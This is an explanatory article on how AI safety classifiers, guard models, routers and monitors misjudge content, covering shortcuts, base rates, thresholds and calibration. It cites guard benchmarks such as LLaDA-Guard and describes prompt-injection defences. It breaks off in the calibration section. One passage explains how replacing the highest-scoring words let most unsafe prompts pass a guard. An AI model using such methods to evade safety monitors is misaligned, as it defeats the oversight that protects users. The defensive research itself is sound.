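# How classifiers and generators fail as parts of AI safety systems

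## What classifiers and generators are, and what a safety system asks of them

Companies that offer a large language model to the public use other components, in addition to the model's training, to keep it from helping an attacker or doing damage on its own. Some of these components check a user's request before the model answers, or check the answer while the model is writing it. Others send a request to a different model, or monitor a long task and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Together they form a safety system. Many of them are language models themselves, or small additions to one.

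How a component can fail depends heavily on what it outputs. A classifier returns a label from a fixed set, such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a score, such as a number between 0 and 1. It can attach the wrong label (misclassification), and its scores can stop matching how often harm occurs (calibration drift). A generator returns free text, such as an answer, a report or a chain of reasoning. It can state something as fact without any basis (fabrication). A component that can only return one of two words cannot fabricate a reason, though it may be wrong just as often.

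Guard models judge whether a prompt or a response breaks a safety policy. Some are classifiers, and others are part classifier and part generator. It is hard to tell which is which from the names researchers give them.

### Output, statistics and architecture

"Generative" can describe a model's output, its statistics or its architecture. In the output sense it just means that the model writes text.

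Statisticians call a classifier discriminative or generative depending on which probability it models. For a text x with label y, a discriminative classifier directly estimates p(y | x), the probability of the label given the text. A generative classifier models p(x | y), how probable the text would be if the label were true, and then finds the label through Bayes' rule, under which p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) × p(y). *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) gives logistic regression as an example of the discriminative approach and naive Bayes, which treats the words of a text as independent, as an example of the generative one. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) traces the comparison to a 1975 analysis by the statistician Bradley Efron and to 2001 work by Ng and Jordan, who found that generative classifiers learn faster from few examples, while discriminative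 ones reach lower error when data is plentiful.

Architecture is also a separate matter. An encoder processes the whole text at once, in both directions, and a classification head (a small final layer) turns the result into one number per label. A decoder language model works from left to right and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

A model can easily have one of these properties without another. Kasa and colleagues train the same kind of left-to-right transformer in two ways that differ only in where the label goes. With the label before the text, the model estimates p(x | y), and it needs one pass per candidate label to find the label under which the text is most probable. With the label after the text, one pass is enough because the label is the next token, but the model no longer strictly represents p(x | y). They call this second version pseudo-generative.

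Papers use the terms "generative" and "discriminative" differently, and the same model can correctly be called either, depending on which property the label describes. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) counts a decoder that emits a one-word verdict as generative because it produces its answer as text. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) counts the same design as discriminative because it estimates p(y | x).

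### One prompt, five guards

A prompt that asks for a fictional character's credit card details is harmless, because no such card exists, but the phrase "credit card details" also appears in harmful requests. Lek and colleagues use a prompt of this kind from XSTest, a test suite for exaggerated caution in language models. Five kinds of guard would each handle such a prompt differently.

An activation probe does not take the text as input at all. While the deployed model processes the prompt, it computes a list of internal numbers, its activations, for every token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest version. The probe takes the activations x₁ to xₙ from one middle layer, multiplies each by a learned weight vector w, and averages the results:

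f = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

It then adds a constant, converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and flags the prompt if that number exceeds a threshold τ. The deployed model has already computed the activations, so this arithmetic is the only extra computation. Running a second, comparably capable language model over all traffic could double the computation. Probes can be more elaborate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one with about 350,000 parameters that updates its score at every token, so it can raise an alarm halfway through an answer.

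An encoder guard takes the prompt as text. LeanGuard, an encoder guard that Na trained, has 395 million parameters and computes a single representation of the whole exchange. Three classification heads then label whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the model complied or refused. LeanGuard does this in one pass and generates no text.

A verdict-token guard is a decoder language model trained to output one word, either "safe" or "unsafe". Although it generates that word as any language model would, it is in practice a classifier, because its output comes from a fixed pair and a developer can use the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as a score.

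A reasoning guard writes first and decides afterwards. It might note that the card's owner is fictional and then conclude that the request is safe. Na writes the probability of a chain of reasoning r and a verdict y as

P(r, y | x) = P(r₁ | x) × P(r₂ | x, r₁) × … × P(y | x, r)

The last factor is important because it makes the verdict depend on text that the guard has just produced. A reasoning guard is therefore part generator and part classifier, and a fabricated step in its reasoning can affect the label. It is also slow. Na estimates that it takes about a hundred times as long as the encoder.

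The extra compute can make a guard more flexible. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a reasoning guard that takes the content and a written policy as input, so a developer can change the rules by editing the policy. A conventional classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples, and must be retrained when the policy changes. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its reasoning guard.

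A class-conditional classifier compares how probable the prompt is under each label, rather than how probable each label is given the prompt. LLaDA-Guard, from Lek and colleagues, hides parts of the prompt and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once assuming the prompt is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities. LLaDA-Guard is built on a masked diffusion model, a language model that fills in hidden words in any order, but as a guard it returns only this score.

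| Guard | What comes out | What it estimates | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | A score | Label given the watched model's activations | Small classifier attached to another model |
| Encoder | Labels with scores | Label given text | Encoder with classification heads |
| Verdict-token guard | One word from a fixed pair | Label given text | Decoder language model |
| Reasoning guard | Free text, then a label | Reasoning and label given text | Decoder language model |
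| Class-conditional classifier | A score | Text given each label | Here, a masked diffusion language model |

Guards built from large language models can also combine these parts in other ways, so knowing that a guard is an LLM tells us very little about how it will fail. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a large language model in which classification heads replace the part that predicts words. The resulting model has 28.7 billion parameters and returns 14 scores, one per category of harm, but it cannot generate text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model family with a generative form that works from the full text and a slightly less accurate streaming form, whose classification head labels each token as it arrives.

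### Gates, routers and monitors

The consequences of a failure depend on the component's role in the safety system. A refusal gate decides whether a request gets an answer, or whether an answer reaches the user. It receives the prompt, and in newer designs the unfinished response as well, and returns a yes or a no. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate at Anthropic that scores the response together with the prompt, in batches of tokens during generation, because an answer in code words can look harmless on its own.

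A gate can fail by letting a harmful answer reach the user, which can't be undone, or by blocking a legitimate request. An earlier version of Anthropic's gate refused 0.38% of production traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues regard as one of the things that limited its use. Their newer system flagged 0.05% in a trial on live traffic. False positives also tend to affect particular people. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledges that a new classifier for its Claude Fable 5 model flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

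A router decides which model or checker handles a request. Anthropic's launch announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers that pick out requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the new model's abilities. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer from the weaker model, so more false positives are acceptable in a router than in a gate. The same classifier can do either job. If a user turns off Anthropic's automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

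Routers also choose between checkers. In a cascade, a check that needs little compute selects the items that a more compute-intensive one examines. A false positive at the first stage wastes a little compute, but a miss is usually final because the better checker never receives the item. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers with high recall to select what its internal reasoning guard reviews in areas such as biology and self-harm.

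A monitor checks a record of a model's behaviour over time, often including its reasoning and tool use, and raises an alarm for someone to review. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a system of classifiers that checks the reasoning and actions of its GPT-6 Astra model for unauthorized behaviour and can stop the activity immediately, which makes it partly a gate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company extends this monitoring to every external use of Astra that involves tools, and that doing so takes significant compute. A false alarm takes up a reviewer's attention or halts legitimate work, possibly hours into a task. A miss lets the behaviour continue, though a later check may still find it if the logs survive.

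### How to measure errors

Most classifiers return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the classifier flags an item. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. *TRACE* (2026) points out that precision alone can mislead, because a classifier can achieve high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content. Many papers therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

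A team has no threshold to adjust when a guard writes only a verdict. Ovalle and colleagues work around this by using the probabilities the guard assigns to its possible verdicts as scores.

A component is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 should turn out to be harmful. A badly calibrated component can still rank items well. Na notes that recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the whole scale leaves it unchanged.

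The remaining quantity is the base rate, the share of all items that are in fact harmful. With a base rate of π, a recall of R and a false positive rate of F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless F is tiny too. Scores calibrated on a test set in which half the items are harmful will also be far too high for traffic in which harm is rare, unless someone corrects for the difference.

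### A million exchanges

Suppose a million exchanges pass through a system and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. That is a realistic order of magnitude. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that, out of 100,000 conversation turns with one of the company's models, about 8.6 would violate its harassment policy and about 70 would violate its policy on sexual content.

Suppose a system screens a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, using a component with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The component catches 90 harmful exchanges and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 10,000. Its precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, is therefore about 0.9%.

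If 100 exchanges are harmful and about a million are harmless, a component with 60% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate catches 60 of the harmful exchanges, misses 40, and flags about 500 harmless ones. Its precision is 60 out of 560, or about 11%.

Better recall would barely raise the precision of the component with the 1% false positive rate. Even if it caught all 100 harmful exchanges, its precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%, because nearly all of its alarms come from harmless traffic.

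Which component is preferable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the alarms go to a team that can read 560 cases, the stricter component lets the team read every flagged case and find 60 harmful exchanges. With the other component, the team can read only 560 of about 10,090 flagged cases, and it will find about five harmful exchanges if it picks at random. If every flagged exchange is refused outright, the stricter component refuses some 9,500 fewer harmless exchanges but lets through 30 more harmful answers. That may well be too many if the answers help someone make a biological weapon. This is a good reason to put a second check behind a lenient threshold, so that a flag leads to a closer look instead of an immediate refusal.

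Average accuracy hides the trade-off between catching harmful items and overloading reviewers. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the component with 90% recall scores 94.5% and the one with 60% recall scores about 80%, even though the first would flag more exchanges than its reviewers could check. On the million exchanges, the first scores 99.0% and the second 99.9%. A component that never flagged anything would score higher than both, at 99.99%, because so few of the exchanges are harmful.

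The same thing happens with real data. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, compares its own test sets, one of them 43.7% harmful, with earlier measurements on real user traffic, only a few percent of which was harmful. One small Qwen3Guard model had a precision of 11.4% on the real traffic, although detectors of that broad type do well on test sets with a lot of harmful content. Differences in policy probably explain some of the gap. Qwen3Guard also covers categories that the Polish scheme leaves out, so a flag that is correct under Qwen3Guard's rules can count as an error under the Polish ones.

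A component that handles all traffic should therefore be judged by its recall at a strict false positive rate. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that deployments often require a rate below 1%, and finds that letting a guard model reason can raise its accuracy while lowering its recall at such limits. Ovalle and colleagues show that two models with similar F1 scores can differ widely in recall at a fixed false positive rate. On harmful requests, their classifier scores 88.8% in F1 and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores 88.5%. When each may flag at most 5% of safe requests, the classifier catches 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek catches 46.6%. Alfano and colleagues set thresholds to flag at most 5% of benign validation sessions, and their probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that monitored the text.

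Even a 5% limit is loose for live traffic, since it would allow about 50,000 false alarms in the million exchanges. Ordinary conversations may trigger false alarms less often than benchmark items do, because most look nothing like a violation, but teams can't assume this in advance. Ovalle and colleagues advise them to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report that their gate flagged 0.05% of traffic. That figure includes correct flags, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%, a hundredth of the benchmark limit.

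## How classifiers misjudge content

Recall and the false positive rate measure how often a classifier is wrong but don't explain why. Many of its errors follow a pattern because it learns from labelled examples and will use any feature that separates the labels, even one that has little to do with harm.

### Why labels reward shortcuts

To train a discriminative classifier, a developer collects N labelled texts and adjusts the model's weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss

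L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

This loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct label, not on how the model arrives at it. Suppose 1,000 training prompts contain the phrase "credit card details" and 950 of them are harmful. A model that gives every such prompt a 95% probability of harm, based on the phrase alone, has an average loss of about 0.20 on these prompts, compared with 0.69 for a model that always gives 50%. Relying on the phrase therefore reduces the loss by about 70%, although the model has learned nothing about whose card it is or why the user wants the details.

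Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. More training often fails to remove it, and Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) explain why in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. Once the shortcut gives confident, correct answers on most examples, the loss on those examples is close to zero and they barely change the weights. Only the exceptions still have much effect, and a large model can memorise them. The three researchers observed this on CivilComments, a collection of online comments used to train toxicity classifiers. The comments that fitted the shortcut soon stopped contributing to training. The exceptions contributed a lot at first, but their influence faded too.

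Lek and colleagues revealed the credit card prompt from XSTest to several guards from left to right, recomputing the score as each part appeared. The verdict-token guards' scores jumped to near-certainty that the prompt was unsafe when "credit card details" appeared. Moving the phrase within the sentence could reverse the verdict, even though the request stayed the same. The researchers then revealed every XSTest prompt in steps of 10% and found similar jumps.

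A jump halfway through a prompt may be reasonable, since a request for someone's credit card details is suspicious until the prompt mentions that the owner is fictional. The reversals are better evidence of a shortcut, because they affect the verdict on the complete prompt.

### False alarms and misses

A shortcut causes a false alarm when a harmless text has the suspicious feature, and a miss when a harmful text lacks it.

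In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms in defences against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a user's input or a web page to override the developer's instructions. The main defences they studied fine-tune a language model on examples labelled "benign" or "attack", so that the model itself learns to refuse attacks. In many of the training examples, the attack comes late in the prompt.

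The researchers put two harmless exam questions into one prompt to test whether the models had learned to treat any text late in a prompt as suspect. A Llama 3 model with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of questions from the MMLU benchmark when they came first and 90% when they came second. Without the defence, those rates were 0.5% and 4%. Adding one word common in attacks, such as "sudo", to a harmless prompt also raised false refusals by up to 50%, while adding technical words of similar length did not.

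Guards that sit outside the model also flag harmless prompts that sound dangerous. PHTest is a set of such prompts, including a question about how to kill a mosquito. In tests by Lek and colleagues, the widely used guard WildGuard passed 77% of them, and the smaller of two Granite Guardian models passed 28%. A guard can do well on this test by flagging very little. The largest ShieldGemma model passed 98%, but its average F1 was 36% on six test sets that also contained harmful items.

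Classifiers often miss harmful content written in professional language. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value a lender assigns to an asset because of its risk, so a request for ways to hide large haircuts may be a request for help misleading investors. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set of 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law. OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 of 0.5% on the prompts, compared with 79% on an older general-purpose benchmark. WildGuard scored 84% on the prompts but 63% on the medical responses.

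Some of these misses are disagreements about policy. For example, Choi and colleagues label as harmful a prompt about how to make a risk-free profit by betting with several bookmakers at once. Many bookmakers forbid this, but it isn't always illegal. Also, domain experts checked only the financial labels. Still, policy disagreements alone are unlikely to explain a score near zero.

A shortcut can produce the right verdict for the wrong reason. Choi and colleagues found that some guard classifiers flagged harmful prompts more often after an attacker had disguised the prompts. They suspect that these classifiers missed the harm in the original wording and were reacting to the form of the disguise.

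The training data often explains which shortcut a guard learns. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces one group of misses to an imbalance in the labels that several guards learned from. Other misses have simpler causes, such as wrong labels in the training data, or harm that a user spreads over several turns while the guard sees only one.

### Familiar and new prompts

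A shortcut that works on the training data usually also works on a test set from the same sources, so ordinary benchmarks may not reveal it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that the accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on public benchmark prompts to 33.8% on new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 percentage points.

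With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight points, far too small to explain a drop of 57. Young suspects that some public prompts were in the guards' training data. Guards that rely on shortcuts could show the same drop without any overlap, if the public prompts share features that the new ones lack. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. A small drop also doesn't mean that a guard is accurate. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored below 80% overall, compared with 85.3% for Qwen3Guard-8B.

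### Scoring the text under each label

If the trouble is that a classifier can get the label right while ignoring most of the text, one remedy is to make it account for the text. A class-conditional classifier has to do so, because it models the text under each label. Bayes' rule turns its two estimates into a verdict:

p(unsafe | x) / p(safe | x) = [p(x | unsafe) / p(x | safe)] × [p(unsafe) / p(safe)]

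The first ratio on the right is the likelihood ratio, and the second depends only on the base rate. Taking logarithms of the likelihood ratio gives the score

s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe)

A positive score means the text is more probable under the unsafe label. If the two labels are equally common, a text with score s has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) of being unsafe, so a score of 0 corresponds to 50%.

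This score is attractive because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), a threshold on the likelihood ratio achieves the highest recall of any test with the same false positive rate. Suppose a gate may flag at most 1% of safe traffic. Flagging a text x uses up p(x | safe) of this allowance and adds p(x | unsafe) to recall. The gate therefore achieves the highest recall by first flagging the texts that add the most recall per unit of allowance, which are those with the highest likelihood ratio p(x | unsafe) / p(x | safe), and continuing until the allowance runs out.

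The lemma assumes that the probabilities are the true ones, not a model's estimates, and that each label stands for a single, fixed distribution of texts. Unsafe traffic doesn't fit the second assumption very well, because it mixes fraud, threats, weapons questions and much else in changing proportions, and attackers rewrite their prompts to get past whatever guard is in place.

The lemma also gives no reason to prefer class-conditional classifiers over discriminative ones. For a fixed base rate, p(unsafe | x) increases with the likelihood ratio, so a discriminative classifier with perfect probabilities would rank all texts in the same order as the likelihood ratio does and achieve the same recall. Any argument for modelling the text must depend on what imperfect models learn from limited data.

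### Estimating the score by hiding words

A left-to-right language model can compute p(x | y) by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words. The masked diffusion model behind LLaDA-Guard has no such direct route, so Lek and colleagues estimate the probability by reconstruction. They hide a random set of tokens S, tell the model to assume that the text is unsafe, and record the log-probability that it gives to each hidden token. They scale the total up by n/|S|, where n is the number of tokens in the text, to make up for the tokens that stayed visible. After repeating this with K different sets, they take the average:

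log p(x | y) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ (n/|Sₖ|) Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens, y), where the inner sum runs over the hidden tokens in Sₖ

They then do the same under the assumption that the text is safe, and subtract.

In this example, the prompt is "What are Batman's credit card details", each word is one token, and the model gives the following probabilities. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity they don't depend on which other words are hidden.

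| Word | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| are | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Batman's | 0.010 | 0.001 | −2.30 |
| credit | 0.02 | 0.08 | +1.39 |
| card | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| details | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.69 |

The score is the sum of the last column, −0.22, which corresponds to a 44% probability of harm, so the guard narrowly lets the prompt through. "Credit" and "details" raise the score, but "Batman's" lowers it because people who want to steal card numbers rarely use that word. If "grandma's" replaces "Batman's" and has a probability of 0.002 in a safe prompt and 0.004 in an unsafe one, the score rises to 2.77, a 94% probability of harm.

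That 94% figure applies when safe and unsafe prompts are equally common. If only 0.01% of traffic were harmful, a prompt with the same score would have about a 0.16% chance of being harmful.

When the guard hides only a few words, the score depends heavily on which ones it hides. Suppose it hides two words at a time in the Batman prompt, so that n/|S| is 3. Hiding "Batman's" and "credit" gives a score of 3 × (−2.30 + 1.39), or about −2.75. Hiding "What" and "details" gives +2.08, and hiding "are" and "card" gives 0. The average is again −0.22, but a guard that used only one of these sets could give a probability of harm as low as 6% or as high as 89%.

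LLaDA-Guard normally uses three random sets for each label and hides 15% of the tokens each time, so it scores at most about 45% of the tokens directly and uses the rest only as context. The total is also not quite the probability of the whole text, because the model fills in each token with most of the text visible, whereas the true probability would require some predictions with little or nothing visible. This may not matter much in practice. Lek and colleagues found that hiding rates up to 40% barely changed the ranking of examples, and that extra sets mainly improved calibration.

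### What LLaDA-Guard achieved

Lek and colleagues started from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 40,000 examples from two public datasets. About 71% came from Aegis 2.0 and the rest from WildGuardMix, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items. The training loss has two parts:

L = L_mod + λ L_gen

L_gen is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability under its true label. L_mod converts the score s into a probability of harm and applies the ordinary cross-entropy loss to it. The weight λ sets the balance between the two.

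The comparison tests LLaDA-Guard and 12 other guards from six families on seven benchmarks that LLaDA-Guard did not train on. Three benchmarks contain prompts, three contain responses together with their prompts, and the seventh is PHTest. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how well a guard ranks items over all thresholds, while F1 uses a fixed threshold of 0.5. The table gives both scores as averages over the six benchmarks other than PHTest.

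| Guard | AUPRC | F1 | Harmless PHTest prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 84.9% | 87.9% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 84.8% | 77.0% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 90.6% | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 82.8% | 80.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 78.1% | 94.8% |

LLaDA-Guard has the highest F1, but it leads WildGuard by less than a tenth of a point. Its main advantage over WildGuard is that it raises far fewer false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. LLaDA-Guard and the verdict-token guard ShieldGemma both raised no false alarms on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts with words typical of prompt injection. On the same set, the false positive rate of one Granite Guardian model rose from 1.8% to 10.6% as the number of such words increased from one to three.

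Part of the lead over Qwen3Guard comes from the fixed threshold. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B ranks the items better, with an AUPRC of 89.8% against 84.5%, but its F1 is almost nine points lower. A developer who could tune the threshold might well prefer Qwen3Guard there. Neither AUPRC nor F1 gives recall at a strict false positive rate, which matters most for a component that handles all traffic.

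The score also lets a developer see which words caused a flag. Lek and colleagues hide one token at a time and measure how far the score falls. They then replace the words that contributed most to the score with ones that fit the safe label. A small number of replacements turned 61% of unsafe prompts into prompts that Qwen3Guard accepted as safe. The rate was 99% on XSTest but only 17% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, so in many texts the harm isn't confined to a few words.

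LLaDA-Guard takes more computation to run than a verdict-token guard. It needs six forward passes through the model, one for each of three sets of hidden tokens under each of two labels, whereas a verdict-token guard usually needs one. The six passes can run in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

### Learning speed and final error

Statisticians have long asked whether a classifier should model the text. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) showed that doing so can help when data is scarce. Many researchers used to avoid it, following Vladimir Vapnik's advice to solve the classification problem directly, without first solving a harder one.

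Logistic regression and naive Bayes both divide the examples with a linear boundary over n features, and differ only in how they choose it. With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the linear boundary with the lowest error, while naive Bayes may settle on a worse one because it assumes that the features are independent within each class, which is usually false.

However, naive Bayes can reach its final error with far fewer training examples. It estimates each feature's frequency under each label separately, by counting. The chance that a given estimate is far off shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, so for n features it needs only on the order of log n examples to get all the estimates roughly right. Logistic regression has to fit all its weights together and needs on the order of n examples. If the number of features grows from a thousand to a million, logistic regression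 needs about a thousand times as many examples, while naive Bayes needs only about twice as many.

The fast rate requires that small errors in the estimates not flip many verdicts. This holds if a good share of the features carry some information about the label, because most scores then end up far from zero. Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 small datasets and mostly found the expected crossover, with naive Bayes ahead at first and logistic regression catching up or overtaking it later.

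*Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"* (Xue and Titterington, 2008) questions the result with new experiments and simulations. Ng and Jordan's formal analysis covers a version of logistic regression that minimises the number of training errors, which people rarely train in practice. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extends the analysis to the usual logistic loss and still finds a requirement proportional to n.

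With transformers, whether a generative or discriminative classifier does better depends on the size of the model. Kasa and colleagues trained five kinds of text classifier from scratch on nine datasets, in 2,835 runs. With a single layer, only the discriminative encoder learned much, regardless of the number of training examples. With 12 layers, the generative models did better when examples were scarce, but their advantage shrank as the data grew. The left-to-right generative classifier was also more sensitive to missing words than the encoder. With 12 layers, its F1 fell by a tenth when about 38% of the words were missing, while the encoder's fell that far only at 51%.

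This suggests that class-conditional guards are most promising for a new type of harm with few labelled examples. For established categories with large datasets, the theory gives no reason to expect them to be more accurate on familiar traffic. But a guard also has to handle unfamiliar traffic, where shortcuts matter more than learning speed.

### Why modelling the whole text can help

Li, Kumar and Pathak argue that a class-conditional model keeps learning after it finds a shortcut, because it must predict every word of a text to give that text a high probability. Every example therefore keeps contributing to training. In their experiment on CivilComments, the contribution of typical comments did not fade as it had for the discriminative model. The final classifier then gives the most weight to the features that most consistently match the label.

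They tested this on five datasets in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the label. In one set of photographs, for example, the task is to recognise blond hair, and hardly any of the blond people are men. The key measure is accuracy on the worst group, usually the examples where the misleading feature suggests the wrong label. The class-conditional classifiers did best under the changed conditions on all five datasets, and on three they also had the best ordinary accuracy.

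CivilComments, the only text dataset, was not one of those three. The researchers trained models of identical size and architecture on it with different objectives. The discriminative model had an ordinary accuracy of 91.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%, while the class-conditional model had 79.8% and 61.4%. The class-conditional model's worst-group accuracy was almost 26 points higher, but its error rate on ordinary comments was more than twice as high, at 20.2% compared with 8.6%. That would be a serious drawback for a gate that handles mostly ordinary traffic.

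The same experiment shows that the benefit came from predicting the text given the label, and not just from a better grasp of language gained by learning to predict text. Li, Kumar and Pathak tested this by training a third version to predict the text first and the label afterwards. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, no better than the plain discriminative version.

They also built an artificial dataset in which one feature determined the label almost perfectly, another agreed with it 90% of the time, and about a thousand more were noise. Logistic regression relied heavily on the 90% feature until it had seen thousands of examples. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple class-conditional method, almost completely ignored that feature after 16. But when they made the reliable feature four times as noisy, logistic regression did better throughout. The class-conditional method gives more weight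 to consistent features, which helps only if the features that indicate harm are the consistent ones. In the haircut example they probably aren't, since most of the words are the same whether or not the request is honest.

### When the estimated likelihoods are poor

The score is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose the true log-probability of a text is −300 if it is safe and −303 if it is unsafe, which gives a score of −3. An error of 1.5% in the unsafe estimate alone could move that estimate to −298.5 and reverse the verdict. In practice many errors cancel, because the same network computes both numbers. The remaining errors are likely to be worst on unusual text, such as specialist jargon that was rare in the training data.

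Training on likelihood also gives a model only a weak incentive to get the label right. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that knowing which of C labels applies reduces a model's loss in predicting the input by at most log C, which is one bit for two labels. If a model needs 3 bits per token to predict a 100-token text, ignoring the label accounts for at most one of those 300 bits.

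In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a class-conditional model classified only 56.8% of images correctly. Adding a classification loss raised this to 83.2% but made the likelihoods slightly worse. On simple images of handwritten digits, the model reached 96.9% without the added loss, so the problem seems to grow with the complexity of the input.

Accurate likelihoods don't guarantee robustness. Fetaya and colleagues constructed a mathematical example in which the model can be as close to the true distribution as one likes, but an attacker can still make it confidently wrong on almost half of all inputs by changing each one slightly. The likelihood the model assigns doesn't fall, so it can't be used to detect the attack. The attack works because, in spaces with many dimensions, a region can hold almost none of the probability and still lie close to a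 large share of the inputs. The image models in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) had very good likelihoods and were about as accurate as discriminative models, but they did not solve the problem of worst-case shifts in the data.

Like Fetaya and colleagues, LLaDA-Guard deals with the weak incentive by adding a classification loss, L_mod, which is cross-entropy on the label. This brings back some of the original problem, because the model can reduce L_mod by exaggerating how much more probable "credit" is in unsafe prompts, without improving its predictions for any other word. Only L_gen counteracts this, by penalising probabilities that don't match how often words occur. The argument that class-conditional training avoids shortcuts therefore applies fully only to L_gen, and how much protection remains depends on λ.

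### Scoring method, backbone or data

Lek and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of their scoring method by having the finished LLaDA-Guard predict the word "safe" or "unsafe" directly, as a verdict-token guard would. On five of the benchmarks, average F1 was 79.2% with direct prediction and 83.3% with the class-conditional score. The gain was less than two points on each of the three prompt benchmarks and about eight or nine points on the two response benchmarks.

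This probably overstates the benefit, because the training had prepared the model to reconstruct text, not to predict a verdict. A fairer test would train a second copy of LLaDA-8B-Instruct on the same 40,000 examples to output a verdict token. Even without such training, the direct version came within about two points of Qwen3Guard 8B, which averages 81.4% on the same five benchmarks. Much of LLaDA-Guard's accuracy therefore seems to come from something other than its scoring method.

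One possible explanation is the guard's backbone, LLaDA. Lek and colleagues note that several rival guards build on stronger language models, which suggests that LLaDA is not simply a better starting point. But LLaDA also differs in that it reads text in both directions, which could explain why the position of a suspicious phrase affects it less. An ordinary encoder might have the same advantage. In the noise tests by Kasa and colleagues, a diffusion model that predicted the label directly was the most robust of the 12-layer classifiers.

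Training data can also make a large difference. When Choi and colleagues removed the specialist examples from their guard's training set, its F1 on specialist prompts fell from 93.3% to 85.3%. This 8-point drop is twice the gain that Lek and colleagues measured for their scoring method, though the test sets differ. Feng and colleagues found that guards trained on Aegis 2.0, or on data derived from it, were much less prone to the shortcut they studied. Those guards predict verdicts in the ordinary way, and Aegis 2.0 also supplied most of LLaDA-Guard's training examples.

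A guard's template can matter more than its scoring method. Lek and colleagues paired the same safe responses first with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones, and asked each guard to judge only the response. With unsafe prompts, the share of responses flagged as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, verdict-token guards that use separate templates for prompts and responses.

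## How calibration drifts after deployment

A developer usually chooses a guard's threshold before launch, but the traffic, the policy and the models keep changing. A score of 0.9 that meant a 90% chance of harm at launch may mean a quite different chance a few months later. The guard still returns scores in the same format, so the change is easy to miss.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a guard's confidence with how often it is right. A guard with two labels picks the more probable one, so its confidence in a verdict lies between 0.5 and 1. Researchers sort N verdicts into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weight each gap by the number of verdicts nₘ in the bin:

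ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 verdicts and three bins.

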